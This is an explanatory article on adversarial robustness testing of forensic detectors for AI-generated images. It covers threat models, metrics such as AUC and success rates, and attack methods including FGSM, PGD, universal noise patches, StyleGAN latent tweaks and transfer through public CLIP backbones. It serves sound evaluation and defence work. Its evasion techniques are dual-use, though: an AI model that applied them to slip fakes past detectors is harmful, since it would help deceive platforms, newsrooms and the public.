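# White-box and black-box attack tests for forensic classifiers: what to run, how to read the results and what to report

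## What forensic classifiers decide and what an attacker can know

A forensic classifier, or detector, is a program that scores an image, video or recording for signs that someone generated or manipulated it. Social media platforms, news organisations and government bodies can use detectors to separate authentic files from fakes. Because people who make fakes have an incentive to evade detection, researchers test detectors by deliberately altering files and counting the detectors' errors. In a white-box test the attacker has the detector's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and in a black-box test the attacker does not.

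The case of Andrew Walz gives an idea of what a small alteration can do. Walz was a fictional candidate for Congress in Rhode Island whose Twitter account carried the platform's blue checkmark. A 17-year-old high school student from upstate New York invented him over the holidays to test Twitter's election-integrity efforts, CBS News reported. The candidate's portrait came from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that serves faces produced by the image generator StyleGAN2. The student, Riley Walz, later recounted that Twitter suspended the account after CNN ran the story on 28 February 2020.

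In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the portrait through one of the best detectors of the time, which rated it 87% fake. They then added a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see, and the same detector rated the new picture 99% real. The student used the unaltered portrait in the hoax, and the altered copy is a laboratory demonstration.

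### From a file to a score to a decision

Some detectors look for flaws that a person could name, such as impossible reflections in the eyes. The more common approach, according to *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024), is to train a neural network on real and generated images until it can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues trained the detector that scored the Walz portrait this way. They used 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator, ProGAN, and the detector also detected images from ten other generators.

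A detector outputs one number, whatever its internal design. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacked images for testing such detectors, defines a detector as a function f that takes an image x and returns a value between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely generated. The image is classified as fake if this score is at or above a threshold τ, and as real if it is below. "87% fake" is a score of this kind. It can be read as an 87% chance that the image is fake only if somebody has checked, on similar files, that images scoring 0.87 are fake 87% of the time.

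A made-up set of scores is enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Files | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five authentic photographs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Five generated images | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |
| The same generated images after an attack | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40 |

With the threshold at 0.50, four of the five generated images in the first two rows score above it, so the true positive rate, the share of fakes that the detector catches, is 80%. One authentic photograph also scores above it, so the false positive rate, the share of authentic files that the detector wrongly labels fake, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses a second fake, so the false positive rate falls to 0% and the true positive rate to 60%. At 0.25, the detector catches every fake but wrongly labels two authentic photographs, so the true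 positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 40%.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how rare fakes are. Carlini and Farid set their threshold at a 5% false positive rate, which they called high because few of the images in circulation are synthetic. If 10,000 uploads include 100 fakes, a detector with that rate flags about 495 authentic files and at most 100 fakes.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, called the AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic file. The ten files above make 25 pairs of one fake and one authentic file, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

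In the third row, the attack has lowered the generated images' scores. None of them now reaches the 0.50 threshold, and the fake scores higher than the real photograph in only 7 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.28. An AUC can fall well below 0.5, the value for random guessing, although people often take that value for the minimum. At 0.28, the detector usually rates a real photograph as more likely to be fake than a generated image. An attacker could instead lower the four detected fakes only to 0.45 and leave alone the one that already scored 0.30, which would get all five past the threshold but leave the AUC at 0.76. This is one reason studies differ in how they define a successful attack.

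A detector can pass a fake as real or label a real file fake. Some attackers will want the second error. A politician caught on a genuine recording, for example, benefits if a detector marks it as generated. Carlini and Farid produced both errors. Eddoubi and colleagues perturb real photographs as well as generated images, and pushing the two groups in opposite directions can lower the AUC to 0.00. Mavali and colleagues define the attacker's aim only as getting a generated image through, though one of their attacks keeps a separate noise pattern for making real images look fake. Carlini and Farid at one point define "false positive" as a fake image classified as real, which is a missed fake under the usual definition, so it helps to check which error a figure counts.

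### What makes a change adversarial

The pattern that Carlini and Farid added to the Walz portrait is an adversarial perturbation, a change δ calculated to make the detector misclassify the altered file. The altered file, x + δ, is called an adversarial example. To pass a fake off as real, the attacker needs f(x + δ) < τ. The attacker can look for the smallest δ that meets this condition, or fix a limit ε in advance, called the perturbation budget, and push the score as low as possible within it. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

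Such small changes work because their effects add up across many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Anyone who holds the detector's parameters can compute its gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the score, and by how much. An attacker can then change every value slightly in the direction that moves the score the way they want.

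Compression and resizing also change pixels, often by more than an attack does, but they make the same changes whichever detector later scores the file. An attacker chooses each change for its effect on the score. To measure how much this matters, Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attack with random noise under the same per-pixel limit. Averaged over seven detectors, the noise cut the AUC by 9.8 to 15.9%, depending on the limit. The attack cut it by 64.8 to 86.8%, even though the attacker never had access to the detector under test.

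Robustness to compression doesn't show that a detector can withstand an attacker. Wang and colleagues blurred and compressed their training images to make their detector more robust. In Carlini and Farid's tests, its AUC was 0.97 on unaltered images and stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression, but it rated the attacked Walz image 99% real.

Carlini and Farid also note that resizing, cropping or recompressing an image often takes more than ten percentage points off the true positive rate, so someone trying to pass off a fake may need to do nothing more. They add that a hoaxer who doesn't need a particular face can keep uploading generated portraits until one is accepted. Against a detector that catches 90% of fakes, this takes ten tries on average, with no perturbation at all. There is some field evidence from phishing detection that simple methods work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues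 (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using any optimisation.

### What the attacker can know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), whose current edition dates from March 2025. The taxonomy uses the term "evasion attack" for altering a file so that a trained model misjudges it. It sorts attackers into white-box, gray-box and black-box by how much they know about the system, and divides black-box evasion further by what the system returns. The scheme applies to detectors as follows.

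| What the attacker has | NIST's label | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture and all parameters | White-box | Computing the gradient of the target detector itself |
| Part of the picture: the architecture, the training data or a public component | Gray-box | Attacking the known part, or building a close stand-in |
| The score for each submitted file | Black-box, score-based | Estimating the gradient by watching the score move |
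| Only the verdict, real or fake | Black-box, decision-based | Searching along the boundary where the verdict flips |
| No access to the target | Black-box, by transfer | Attacking a surrogate, a detector the attacker does hold, in the hope that the result carries over |

An attacker can fit more than one row, so the rows aren't a strict ranking. Vassilev and colleagues list query access, the ability to submit files and read the answers, as a capability, and treat knowledge of the system as a separate dimension. For example, someone who has downloaded the public part of a detector may also be paying for its scores.

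NIST's definition of white-box is also stricter than the common one. It requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data. NIST gives an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as an example of gray-box, whereas forensic papers generally call that attacker white-box. The looser usage matters little for evasion, because computing the gradient requires the parameters but not the training images. The stricter definition is still useful because it covers knowledge of any defences the operator has put around the model. Mavali and colleagues point out that operators of closed systems generally disclose neither the detector nor the preprocessing that files go through first. An attacker who has a leaked copy of the parameters but doesn't know that the service shrinks every upload still lacks important knowledge of the system.

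Vassilev and colleagues consider white-box assumptions very strong and justify them as a way to test against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical. For forensic detectors, the case in between, where the attacker knows part of the model, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many recent detectors take a large pre-trained vision model (the "backbone"), such as OpenAI's CLIP, leave it frozen, and train only a small classifier (the "head") on top. Even if the head is secret, an attacker can download the backbone, which does nearly all of the computation.

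Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested how far the public part alone takes an attacker. Their measure is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors, at a budget of 8/255. Against a CLIP-based detector, full white-box access gave 100%. An attacker who knew only the backbone, but who trained a substitute head on the same images as the defender and with the same augmentation (the random edits applied to training images), also got 100%. They then took knowledge away piece by piece:

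- With only 200 of the defender's training images, the rate was 98.5%.
- With the defender's images but no knowledge of the augmentation, it was again 98.5%.
- With a different training set altogether, it fell to 85%.
- With a different training set and no knowledge of the augmentation, it fell to 70%.

Attacks became less effective when the attacker did not know the backbone than when only the head was unknown. Perturbations computed on CLIP fooled a detector built on Swin about 56% of the time, and one built on DINOv2 no more than 10% of the time. When the attacker had full access, the DINOv2 detector was fooled 62% of the time, less often than the others. These results come from three backbones and one research group, but they suggest that keeping the head secret protects very little when attackers can guess the backbone.

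Papers use different names for this middle position. Musso and colleagues call their attack gray-box. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) assumes much the same access, white-box to the public backbone and none to the detector built on it, but describes the detector as "a complete black box". It also assumes the attacker knows whether the image is wholly synthetic or a local edit, which is reasonable for someone who made the image. A reader who relied on the label alone could group this attack with ones that assume no access to any part of the target.

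Carlini and Farid's black-box attacker also knows more than the name suggests. The attacker doesn't know the detector's exact details, but does know that a detector is in place and what type it is. They assume this deliberately, following the old security principle that a defence isn't worth much if it works only while nobody knows about it. In practice their attacker had a further advantage, because they trained their surrogate on images from ProGAN, which also produced every fake in the target's training set. The surrogate was a smaller network and a worse detector, so it wasn't a copy of the target, but by NIST's definitions the setting leans towards gray-box. They report that their black-box attack reduced the AUC from 0.96 to 0.22 under these conditions.

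A success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had access to. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked a retrained version of Wang's detector several times with the same method and the same budget, 16/255, and recorded the percentage by which its AUC fell. The fall was 100% when the attack used the detector's own parameters. It was 99.3% when the attack used only a detector by Corvi and colleagues, whose architecture is a modification of Wang's. An attack computed jointly on the six other detectors in the study reduced the AUC by 73.5%, and one computed on a single detector of a different design reduced it by 3.6%. The last three are black-box results. An attacker who has a detector with a similar architecture can reverse the target's ranking almost completely, but someone who saw only the 3.6% would conclude that the target is nearly immune.

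## Defining a successful attack before testing

The figures of 100%, 73.5% and 3.6% for the retrained Wang detector are falls in AUC. Many other studies count the files that get past the detector, but they differ in which files they count. Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which error counts as success, where the threshold sits, which files to count, how much the attack may change them, and which number will summarise the result. A tester who decides afterwards can pick whichever version looks best. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove if it doesn't state the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits.

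### Which error, and at what threshold

Success rates should be reported separately for fakes classified as real and real files classified as fake, because one can be much harder to achieve than the other, and a pooled rate would hide the difference. Carlini and Farid tested both on Wang's detector by flipping only the lowest-order bit of a pixel's colour values, which changes each value by one step on the scale of 255. Flipping it in 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes classified as real, but getting half of the real images classified as fake required flipping it in just under 7%. They found this somewhat surprising and did not explain it.

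Some detectors have more than two output classes. The detector built by Frank and colleagues also identifies the generator, so it can mistake a ProGAN image for a BigGAN image. That mistake doesn't help an attacker, because the detector still classifies the image as fake. Carlini and Farid therefore counted an attack on this detector as successful only when the detector classified the image as real.

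Whether a fake is "classified as real" depends on the threshold. Testers usually score authentic, unattacked files, choose a threshold that wrongly flags an acceptable share of them, and keep it fixed. The higher the threshold, the less an attacker has to lower each fake's score. Readjusting the threshold after seeing the attacked files can be worthwhile, but it makes this a different test, of a detector whose operator already knows about the attack.

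### Which files count

Suppose a tester has 1,000 fakes. Detector A catches 900 of them before the attack and 300 after it. Detector B catches 500 before and 250 after. Each detector still misses every fake it missed before the attack.

| Measure of success | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed after the attack, out of all fakes | 700/1,000 = 70% | 750/1,000 = 75% |
| Fakes newly missed, out of those first caught | 600/900 = 66.7% | 250/500 = 50% |
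| Fall in the detection rate | 90% − 30% = 60 points | 50% − 25% = 25 points |

Detector B looks more robust than A if the tester counts only the fakes each detector caught before the attack, but less robust if the tester counts all the fakes. An operator who expects attacked fakes should prefer A, because it catches 300 of them and B catches 250. Counting only the fakes caught before the attack is better for judging the attack's effect, because it excludes images the detector had already missed.

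Published studies use both denominators. *TIGA* (2026), which presents an attack on detectors of AI-generated images, counts the fakes that the target labelled "fake" before the attack and "real" after it. Musso and colleagues likewise started from correctly classified images. Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement is common but that papers differ on it. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, say that the attacker also succeeds when the detector misses an unperturbed fake. This makes sense for someone who only wants to post the picture, but the attack did not cause the miss.

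A reader can convert between the three measures if the study gives the detection rate before and after the attack and no fake goes from missed to caught. But a perturbation can make the detector catch a fake it had missed. If Detector A caught 20 of its 100 original misses after the attack and its total was still 300, then it caught only 280 of the original 900 again, and the middle figure would be 68.9%. The safest approach is to keep every file's scores from before and after the attack.

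### What a fall in AUC measures

Eddoubi and colleagues define the attack success rate without counting files at all:

attack success rate = 100 × (clean AUC − attacked AUC) / clean AUC

They chose this because nobody had calibrated the detectors' thresholds on their images, so the detection rate would have depended partly on an arbitrary threshold.

This "success rate" is easy to misread as a share of files. If a detector's AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.5, it is no better than chance at telling fakes from photographs, but the formula gives 100 × 0.49/0.99, or about 49%. A reader might conclude that the detector still catches half the fakes. The formula reaches 100% only when the AUC is 0, which means every photograph scores higher than every fake. The rate can also be negative. In one of the RAID tests, perturbations computed on one detector slightly raised the AUC of another, giving a success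 rate of −4.5%.

The success rate that corresponds to guessing also depends on the detector's clean AUC. A detector that starts at 0.70 reaches guessing at a success rate of 29%. At a budget of 32/255, the RAID images reduced the AUC of the Effort detector from 0.70 to 0.48 and that of DDD from 0.89 to 0.57. Eddoubi and colleagues report success rates of 30.7% for Effort and 35.1% for DDD. The attack has a higher success rate against DDD, yet DDD still ranks fakes above photographs more often than not, and Effort no longer does. It's better to compare the clean and attacked AUCs directly than to rely on the percentage.

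An attack can also succeed completely while the AUC falls only modestly. In the earlier ten-file example, the attacker moved every fake just below the threshold, but the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.76. The success rate is 100% when calculated by counting files and 13.6% when calculated with the AUC formula.

### Attacking fakes only, or photographs as well

RAID attacks real photographs as well as fakes. Demchenko and colleagues perturbed only the fakes, to mimic how attacks would occur in practice. Someone trying to pass off a generated portrait has no control over the real photographs that other people upload.

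Whether the attacker perturbs only the fakes or also the photographs has a large effect on the AUC. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99 before the attack and wrongly flags 5% of photographs at its threshold, and the attacker stops perturbing each file as soon as its score crosses that threshold. If the attacker perturbs only the fakes, they end up just below the threshold, where they still outscore about 95% of the photographs. The AUC is then about 0.95, and the AUC formula gives a success rate of about 4%. If the attacker also pushes every photograph just above the threshold, every photograph outscores every fake, so the AUC is 0 and the success rate is 100%, even though the fakes were perturbed in exactly the same way.

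An attack that changes only fakes can also take the AUC close to 0, because most attacks keep lowering a fake's score after it crosses the threshold. Carlini and Farid reduced the AUC to 0.0005 this way, with full access to the detector. An AUC that low requires pushing the fakes below even the photographs that already had very low scores. When an attack changes both classes, the fakes' scores fall and the photographs' scores rise, so neither has to move as far. An AUC of 0.20 from a test on fakes alone is therefore stronger evidence against a detector than 0.20 from a test on both classes, other things being equal.

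RAID includes the original images, so a tester can compute the AUC from the attacked fakes and the untouched photographs. The tester can then use the attacked photographs to measure the opposite error separately, ideally as the share of them that the detector flags as fake.

### When to use AUC and when to fix the false positive rate

AUC is a sensible choice when a detector has no usable threshold, because it doesn't require one. The detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked are an example. They rebuild the image under test with an image generator's autoencoder, the component that compresses an image into a compact code and decodes it again. If the rebuilt image is very close to the original, the original probably came from that generator. The method doesn't supply a threshold because it involves no classifier training, and its scores shift from one dataset to another, so any threshold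 would be hard to defend.

A platform that flags uploads does have to pick a threshold, and the AUC can hide what happens there. Imagine two detectors under attack, both with an AUC of 0.75:

- With the first, half of the fakes score above every photograph, and the other half are scattered among the photographs at random. At a 5% false positive rate it catches 52.5% of the fakes.
- With the second, every fake scores above the lowest 75% of photographs and below the remaining 25%. At a 5% false positive rate it catches none.

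For a deployed system, the tester should also report the detection rate before and after the attack, at a false positive rate the operator could accept. This requires enough authentic files. Demchenko and colleagues used 100, so a 1% false positive rate would depend on a single photograph.

Carlini and Farid report some of their results this way. At a 5% false positive rate, a very small perturbation reduced the share of fakes caught to 50%, and one five times larger reduced it to 0.1%. They describe the 50% as chance performance, which is misleading. At that false positive rate, a detector that flags files at random would catch 5% of the fakes, so 50% is ten times better than chance and 0.1% is far worse.

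### Limits on the change

Testers usually limit the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule for adding up many small changes into one number. Three are common, here with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **ℓ0** counts how many values change, however large each change is.
- **ℓ2** is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any single value. Budgets such as 8/255 are ℓ∞ limits.

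Carlini and Farid illustrate ℓ0 and ℓ2 with a single pixel that turns from black to white. The norms differ in how they rank that change against a faint change to a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value in the image moves by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits the faint change to the whole image and forbids the white pixel. An ℓ0 limit of 3 does the reverse. A claim of robustness therefore applies only to the norm in which it is stated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 may reveal something useful about that defence but doesn't refute the claim, because the attack's change to an image of this size could have an ℓ2 size of nearly 39.

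A test report has to specify both how many values an attack may change and by how much, because "changes 1% of the image" can describe either an invisible change or an obvious one. Carlini and Farid flipped the lowest-order bit in 1% of the pixels, which nobody could see. In another attack, they overlaid a patch of noise that also covered about 1% of the image and was plainly visible. The report also has to specify whether it counts pixels or colour values, since one pixel has three.

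A limit can be too small to matter in practice. Carlini and Farid got half of the fakes past the detector at an ℓ2 distance of 0.02. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each value by roughly a hundredth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. They found that saving the image removed the attack, so they switched to changes of a full step. At the other extreme, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, so no detector can do better than guessing.

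Real attackers don't have to respect any of these norms. Carlini and colleagues call norm bounds a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a system that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an attacker may change the file in some other way.

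### What a budget looks like, and why budgets must match

An ℓ∞ budget doesn't measure how much an attack degrades an image. Eddoubi and colleagues measured this on the RAID images with two standard metrics. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and is 0 for identical images. The table lists the average SSIM and LPIPS alongside the success rates against the retrained Wang detector, for the white-box attack and for the black-box attack computed on the six other detectors.

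| Budget | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 100% | 53.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 100% | 73.5% |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100% | 95.8% |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call these perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. They say that low measured distortion doesn't establish that people can't see the change, and that the two larger budgets introduce clearly measurable structural changes. Much of the literature is less careful. Demchenko and colleagues, for instance, call their perturbations imperceptible at budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. They may well be right at the lower end, but establishing this requires people to look at the images. *TIGA* reports BRISQUE, which rates the final image for visible artefacts without comparing it to the original. An image can therefore score well even if the attack has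 changed it a great deal.

The table also shows why white-box and black-box results should be compared at the same budget. Researchers commonly use 8/255 for white-box attacks and larger budgets for transfer attacks, so someone who took each figure from its usual setting could compare 100% with 95.8% and conclude that hiding the detector's parameters gains the defender almost nothing. At 8/255 for both, the comparison is 100% with 53.8%. The black-box attacker can make up most of the difference, but only by changing each value in the image about four times as much, which lowers the mean SSIM from 0.85 to 0.47. The files, the direction of error and the summary statistic also have to match.

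The white-box success rate is 100% at all three budgets, so the budgets are too large to show how little change the attacker needed. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the budget, over a range wide enough for the attack to reach 100%. Carlini and Farid give such a curve for flipped bits in Wang's detector, and each point on it would give a different impression of the detector if quoted alone. Changing 1% of the pixels fooled it on half of the fakes, changing 2% fooled it on 71.3%, changing 4% fooled it on 89.7%, and changing 11% fooled it on nearly all of them.

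If an attack searches for the smallest change that works and has no upper limit, it should eventually succeed on every file. The success rate is then uninformative, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the average or median size of the change. In the flipped-bit attack, the median change is about 1% of the pixels.

### Several attacks on the same file

Most tests run more than one attack, so the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose that Detector A detects 900 fakes and that two attacks each get 300 of them past it. The average success rate is 33.3%, but it doesn't show what share of the fakes at least one attack can get through. That share is 33.3% if both attacks succeed on the same 300 fakes and 66.7% if they succeed on different ones.

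The alternative is the worst case per file, which counts a file as a success if any of the attacks worked on it. Write s(a, x) = 1 if attack a succeeds on file x, and 0 if it fails. For N files, the worst-case success rate is

(1/N) × Σₓ maxₐ s(a, x)

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results this way if all the attacks are held to the same limits. Combining results from an ℓ∞ attack and a visible patch would give a number that doesn't describe any stated attacker.

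Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this rule into a test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image. They tried it on more than 50 general image classifiers, none of them forensic. One of these, a defended model by Xiao and colleagues, classified 79.28% of images correctly without an attack. Its accuracy under each of the four attacks was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, so the third attack did not lower it at all. The average is 43.0%, but the model classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks, which is the worst case per image. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%. The average is even more misleading for a model by Pang and colleagues, where two of the attacks reduced accuracy to 0% but the average over all four is 31.3%.

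The best single attack is often nearly as good as the combination. For the first model in Croce and Hein's results, the strongest attack left an accuracy of 59.54% and all four together left 59.53%. But nobody knows beforehand which attack will be strongest. In the RAID tests at 32/255, the Common Weakness Attack, which is designed to transfer between detectors, had a success rate of 74.1% against Cavia and colleagues' detector, compared with 61.5% for the standard gradient attack, PGD (projected gradient descent). Against Ojha and colleagues' detector, PGD did better, with 88.9% compared with 70.9%.

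AutoAttack is still used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which runs it on 1,024 images per model. A forensic tester can adopt AutoAttack's way of counting but can't run the whole package unchanged, because one of its attacks needs scores for at least four classes and a detector usually has two. If the summary measure is AUC, the equivalent is to keep each fake's lowest score across all attacks and compute the AUC from those scores. Averaging the AUCs of separate attacks doesn't give the same result.

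Adding attacks can only make the worst case worse, so two detectors have to be compared on the same list of attacks. The worst-case figure also assumes that the attacker can tell which altered copy got through. A white-box attacker can do this by running the detector on each copy, and so can anyone who is allowed to submit several copies and see the results. The success rate of each attack on its own is more realistic for an attacker who gets one upload and no feedback, because that attacker has to choose one attack in advance.

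## Testing with full knowledge of the detector

A tester who has the detector's parameters can compute which changes to a file will lower its score. This is the most direct way to find out how badly the detector can fail. It also checks the attack code, which is unlikely to defeat a detector with secret parameters if it can't defeat one with known parameters. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each detector using its own parameters before trying transfer attacks. Some detectors work by rebuilding images with a generator's autoencoder, which whoever made the fake already has. Demchenko and colleagues therefore consider the usual white-box and black-box labels unsuitable for these detectors.

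The main danger in a white-box test is that a badly configured attack fails and the detector looks robust.

### Two ways to state the attack

The attacker can look for the smallest change δ that takes a fake below the threshold, or push the fake's score as low as possible within a budget ε. Researchers often describe the second approach as maximising the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's output is. A fake's loss rises as its score falls.

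Gradient descent, the standard method of improving a solution in small downhill steps, can't easily handle the threshold condition in the smallest-change version. Carlini and Farid therefore minimised a sum instead:

‖δ‖₂ + c × f(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much the score matters compared with the size of the change. If c is too small, the change stays tiny and the detector still catches the fake. If c is too large, the attack pushes the fake further below the threshold than necessary, which alters the image more. The search for c began with the interval from 0 to 100 and repeatedly halved it, running 1,000 optimisation steps for each value tried.

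This search produces a distance for every file, and sorting the distances gives the success rate at every budget. The budgeted version needs no c, but it shows only whether the attack succeeds at one budget, so the tester has to repeat it for each budget of interest. Recent tests of image detectors, including RAID, mostly use the budgeted version, which makes it easy to compare detectors at the same budget.

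### A detector simple enough to attack by hand

A detector could multiply each of an image's 150,528 colour values by a fixed weight and add up the results. If p is the probability it assigns to the image being fake, the total is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A fake with p = 0.88 has log-odds of about 1.99.

The gradient of this detector is just its list of weights. To hide a fake, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute size and each value moves by 1/255, the log-odds fall by

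150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The new log-odds are about −3.9, which is a probability of 2%. Each value contributes very little, but all the contributions have the same sign.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, moving each value up or down at random typically shifts the log-odds by about 0.015, which changes the 88% by less than 0.2 percentage points.

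The smallest-change version of the attack needs even less, since moving every value by about a third of 1/255 lowers the fake's score to 50%. An ordinary image file can't store changes smaller than 1/255, but the attacker can get the same effect by moving about a third of the values by 1/255.

### From one step to many

The attack on the toy detector is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes a file once, by the whole budget:

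x − ε × sign(∇f(x))

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score, and "sign" keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. No attack within the same per-value limit can lower a linear detector's score further. But a neural network's gradient changes with the image, so a direction that lowers the score at first may raise it again before the step is complete.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

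1. Start from the file, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current version of the file.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Clip any value outside the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version with the lowest score.

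For a colour value of 250, a budget of 8 allows anything from 242 to 258, and clipping lowers the upper limit to 255. If the random start is 247, the step size is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing towards higher values, the value goes to 249, 251, 253 and 255, then stays there.

The number of steps multiplied by the step size has to be large enough for a value to reach any point in the budget, which can mean crossing a distance of 2ε from a random start. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth over the best point without settling on it. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes that clipping can interfere with some gradient methods, so a tester who replaces the signed step with another optimiser should check that the attack still makes progress.

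A restart repeats the whole procedure from another random point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured what extra steps and restarts add. They attacked a handwritten-digit recognition network that they had trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every row below is for the same network.

| Attack | Steps | Runs from random starts | Network's accuracy |
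|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

A tester who ran only FGSM would report an error rate of 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% that the longest test found.

Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. The group concluded that attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they couldn't exclude isolated exceptions. Restarts still lowered accuracy in the table, presumably because a small difference in loss is enough to push an image across the decision boundary when it is already close.

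No fixed number of attack steps suits every detector. For a perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1, but they cite a case that needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They also report that using at least ten random starts has proved effective. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so shortening the attack doesn't make the test more realistic.

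### The 2020 attacks on Wang's detector

Carlini and Farid's white-box experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the detectors they attacked were trained to detect images from an older family of generators. But the experiments still show how many kinds of attack are possible with full knowledge of the detector. The main target was Wang and colleagues' detector, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image-classification network). Carlini and Farid drew 10,000 fakes at random from the 94,036 images that Wang's group released.

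Their first attack tried to flip the lowest-order bit of as few pixels as possible. It began with a successful perturbation of at most 1/255 per value, restored the pixels that had changed least, barred them from changing again and repeated the search on the rest. This attack produced the success rates given earlier for flipped bits, such as 71.3% at 2% of the pixels. When they instead minimised the score within a fixed limit, changing 40% of the pixels reduced the AUC from 0.966 to 0.27. Lowering the AUC that far is harder than getting fakes past the threshold, so this result is not necessarily weaker than the first.

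Each of these perturbations works on one image and took under 0.1 seconds to compute. Two other attacks produce something that an attacker can reuse:

- **A universal patch.** They optimised one visible square of noise, 24 by 24 pixels, on 5,000 images that were not in the test set. Pasting it onto the test fakes reduced the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085.
- **A change inside the generator.** StyleGAN builds a face from two inputs, one for broad attributes such as pose and one for fine detail such as freckles. They searched for a single setting of the second input that would make the detector accept whatever face the first one produced. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and the faces remained equally photorealistic.

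Someone with access to the detector has to compute the patch or the setting, but anyone can use it afterwards. The StyleGAN attack also falls outside the usual budgets, because it generates a slightly different picture from the start instead of making a small change to an existing one.

The attack also worked on Frank and colleagues' detector. Flipping the lowest-order bit in half the pixels reduced its detection rate for ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

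White-box results can also show what a detector relies on. Fooling Wang's detector took a far smaller perturbation than fooling an ordinary image classifier of the same design. Carlini and Farid give the factor as over 16 in one passage and roughly 10 in another. When they averaged the perturbations from 2,000 attacked StyleGAN images, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected that the training data contained a JPEG artefact but had not confirmed it. If they were right, the detector had partly learned to recognise how files were compressed, which its good results on unattacked images would not have shown.

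### Attacking the whole detector

A detector in use often does more than run one network. It may shrink and recompress each upload, score several crops, average the results and decline to judge uncertain cases. A white-box test has to attack all of these steps together, which usually means designing an adaptive attack, one built for that particular detector. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it doesn't include one. Running well-known attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers chose those settings for other defences.

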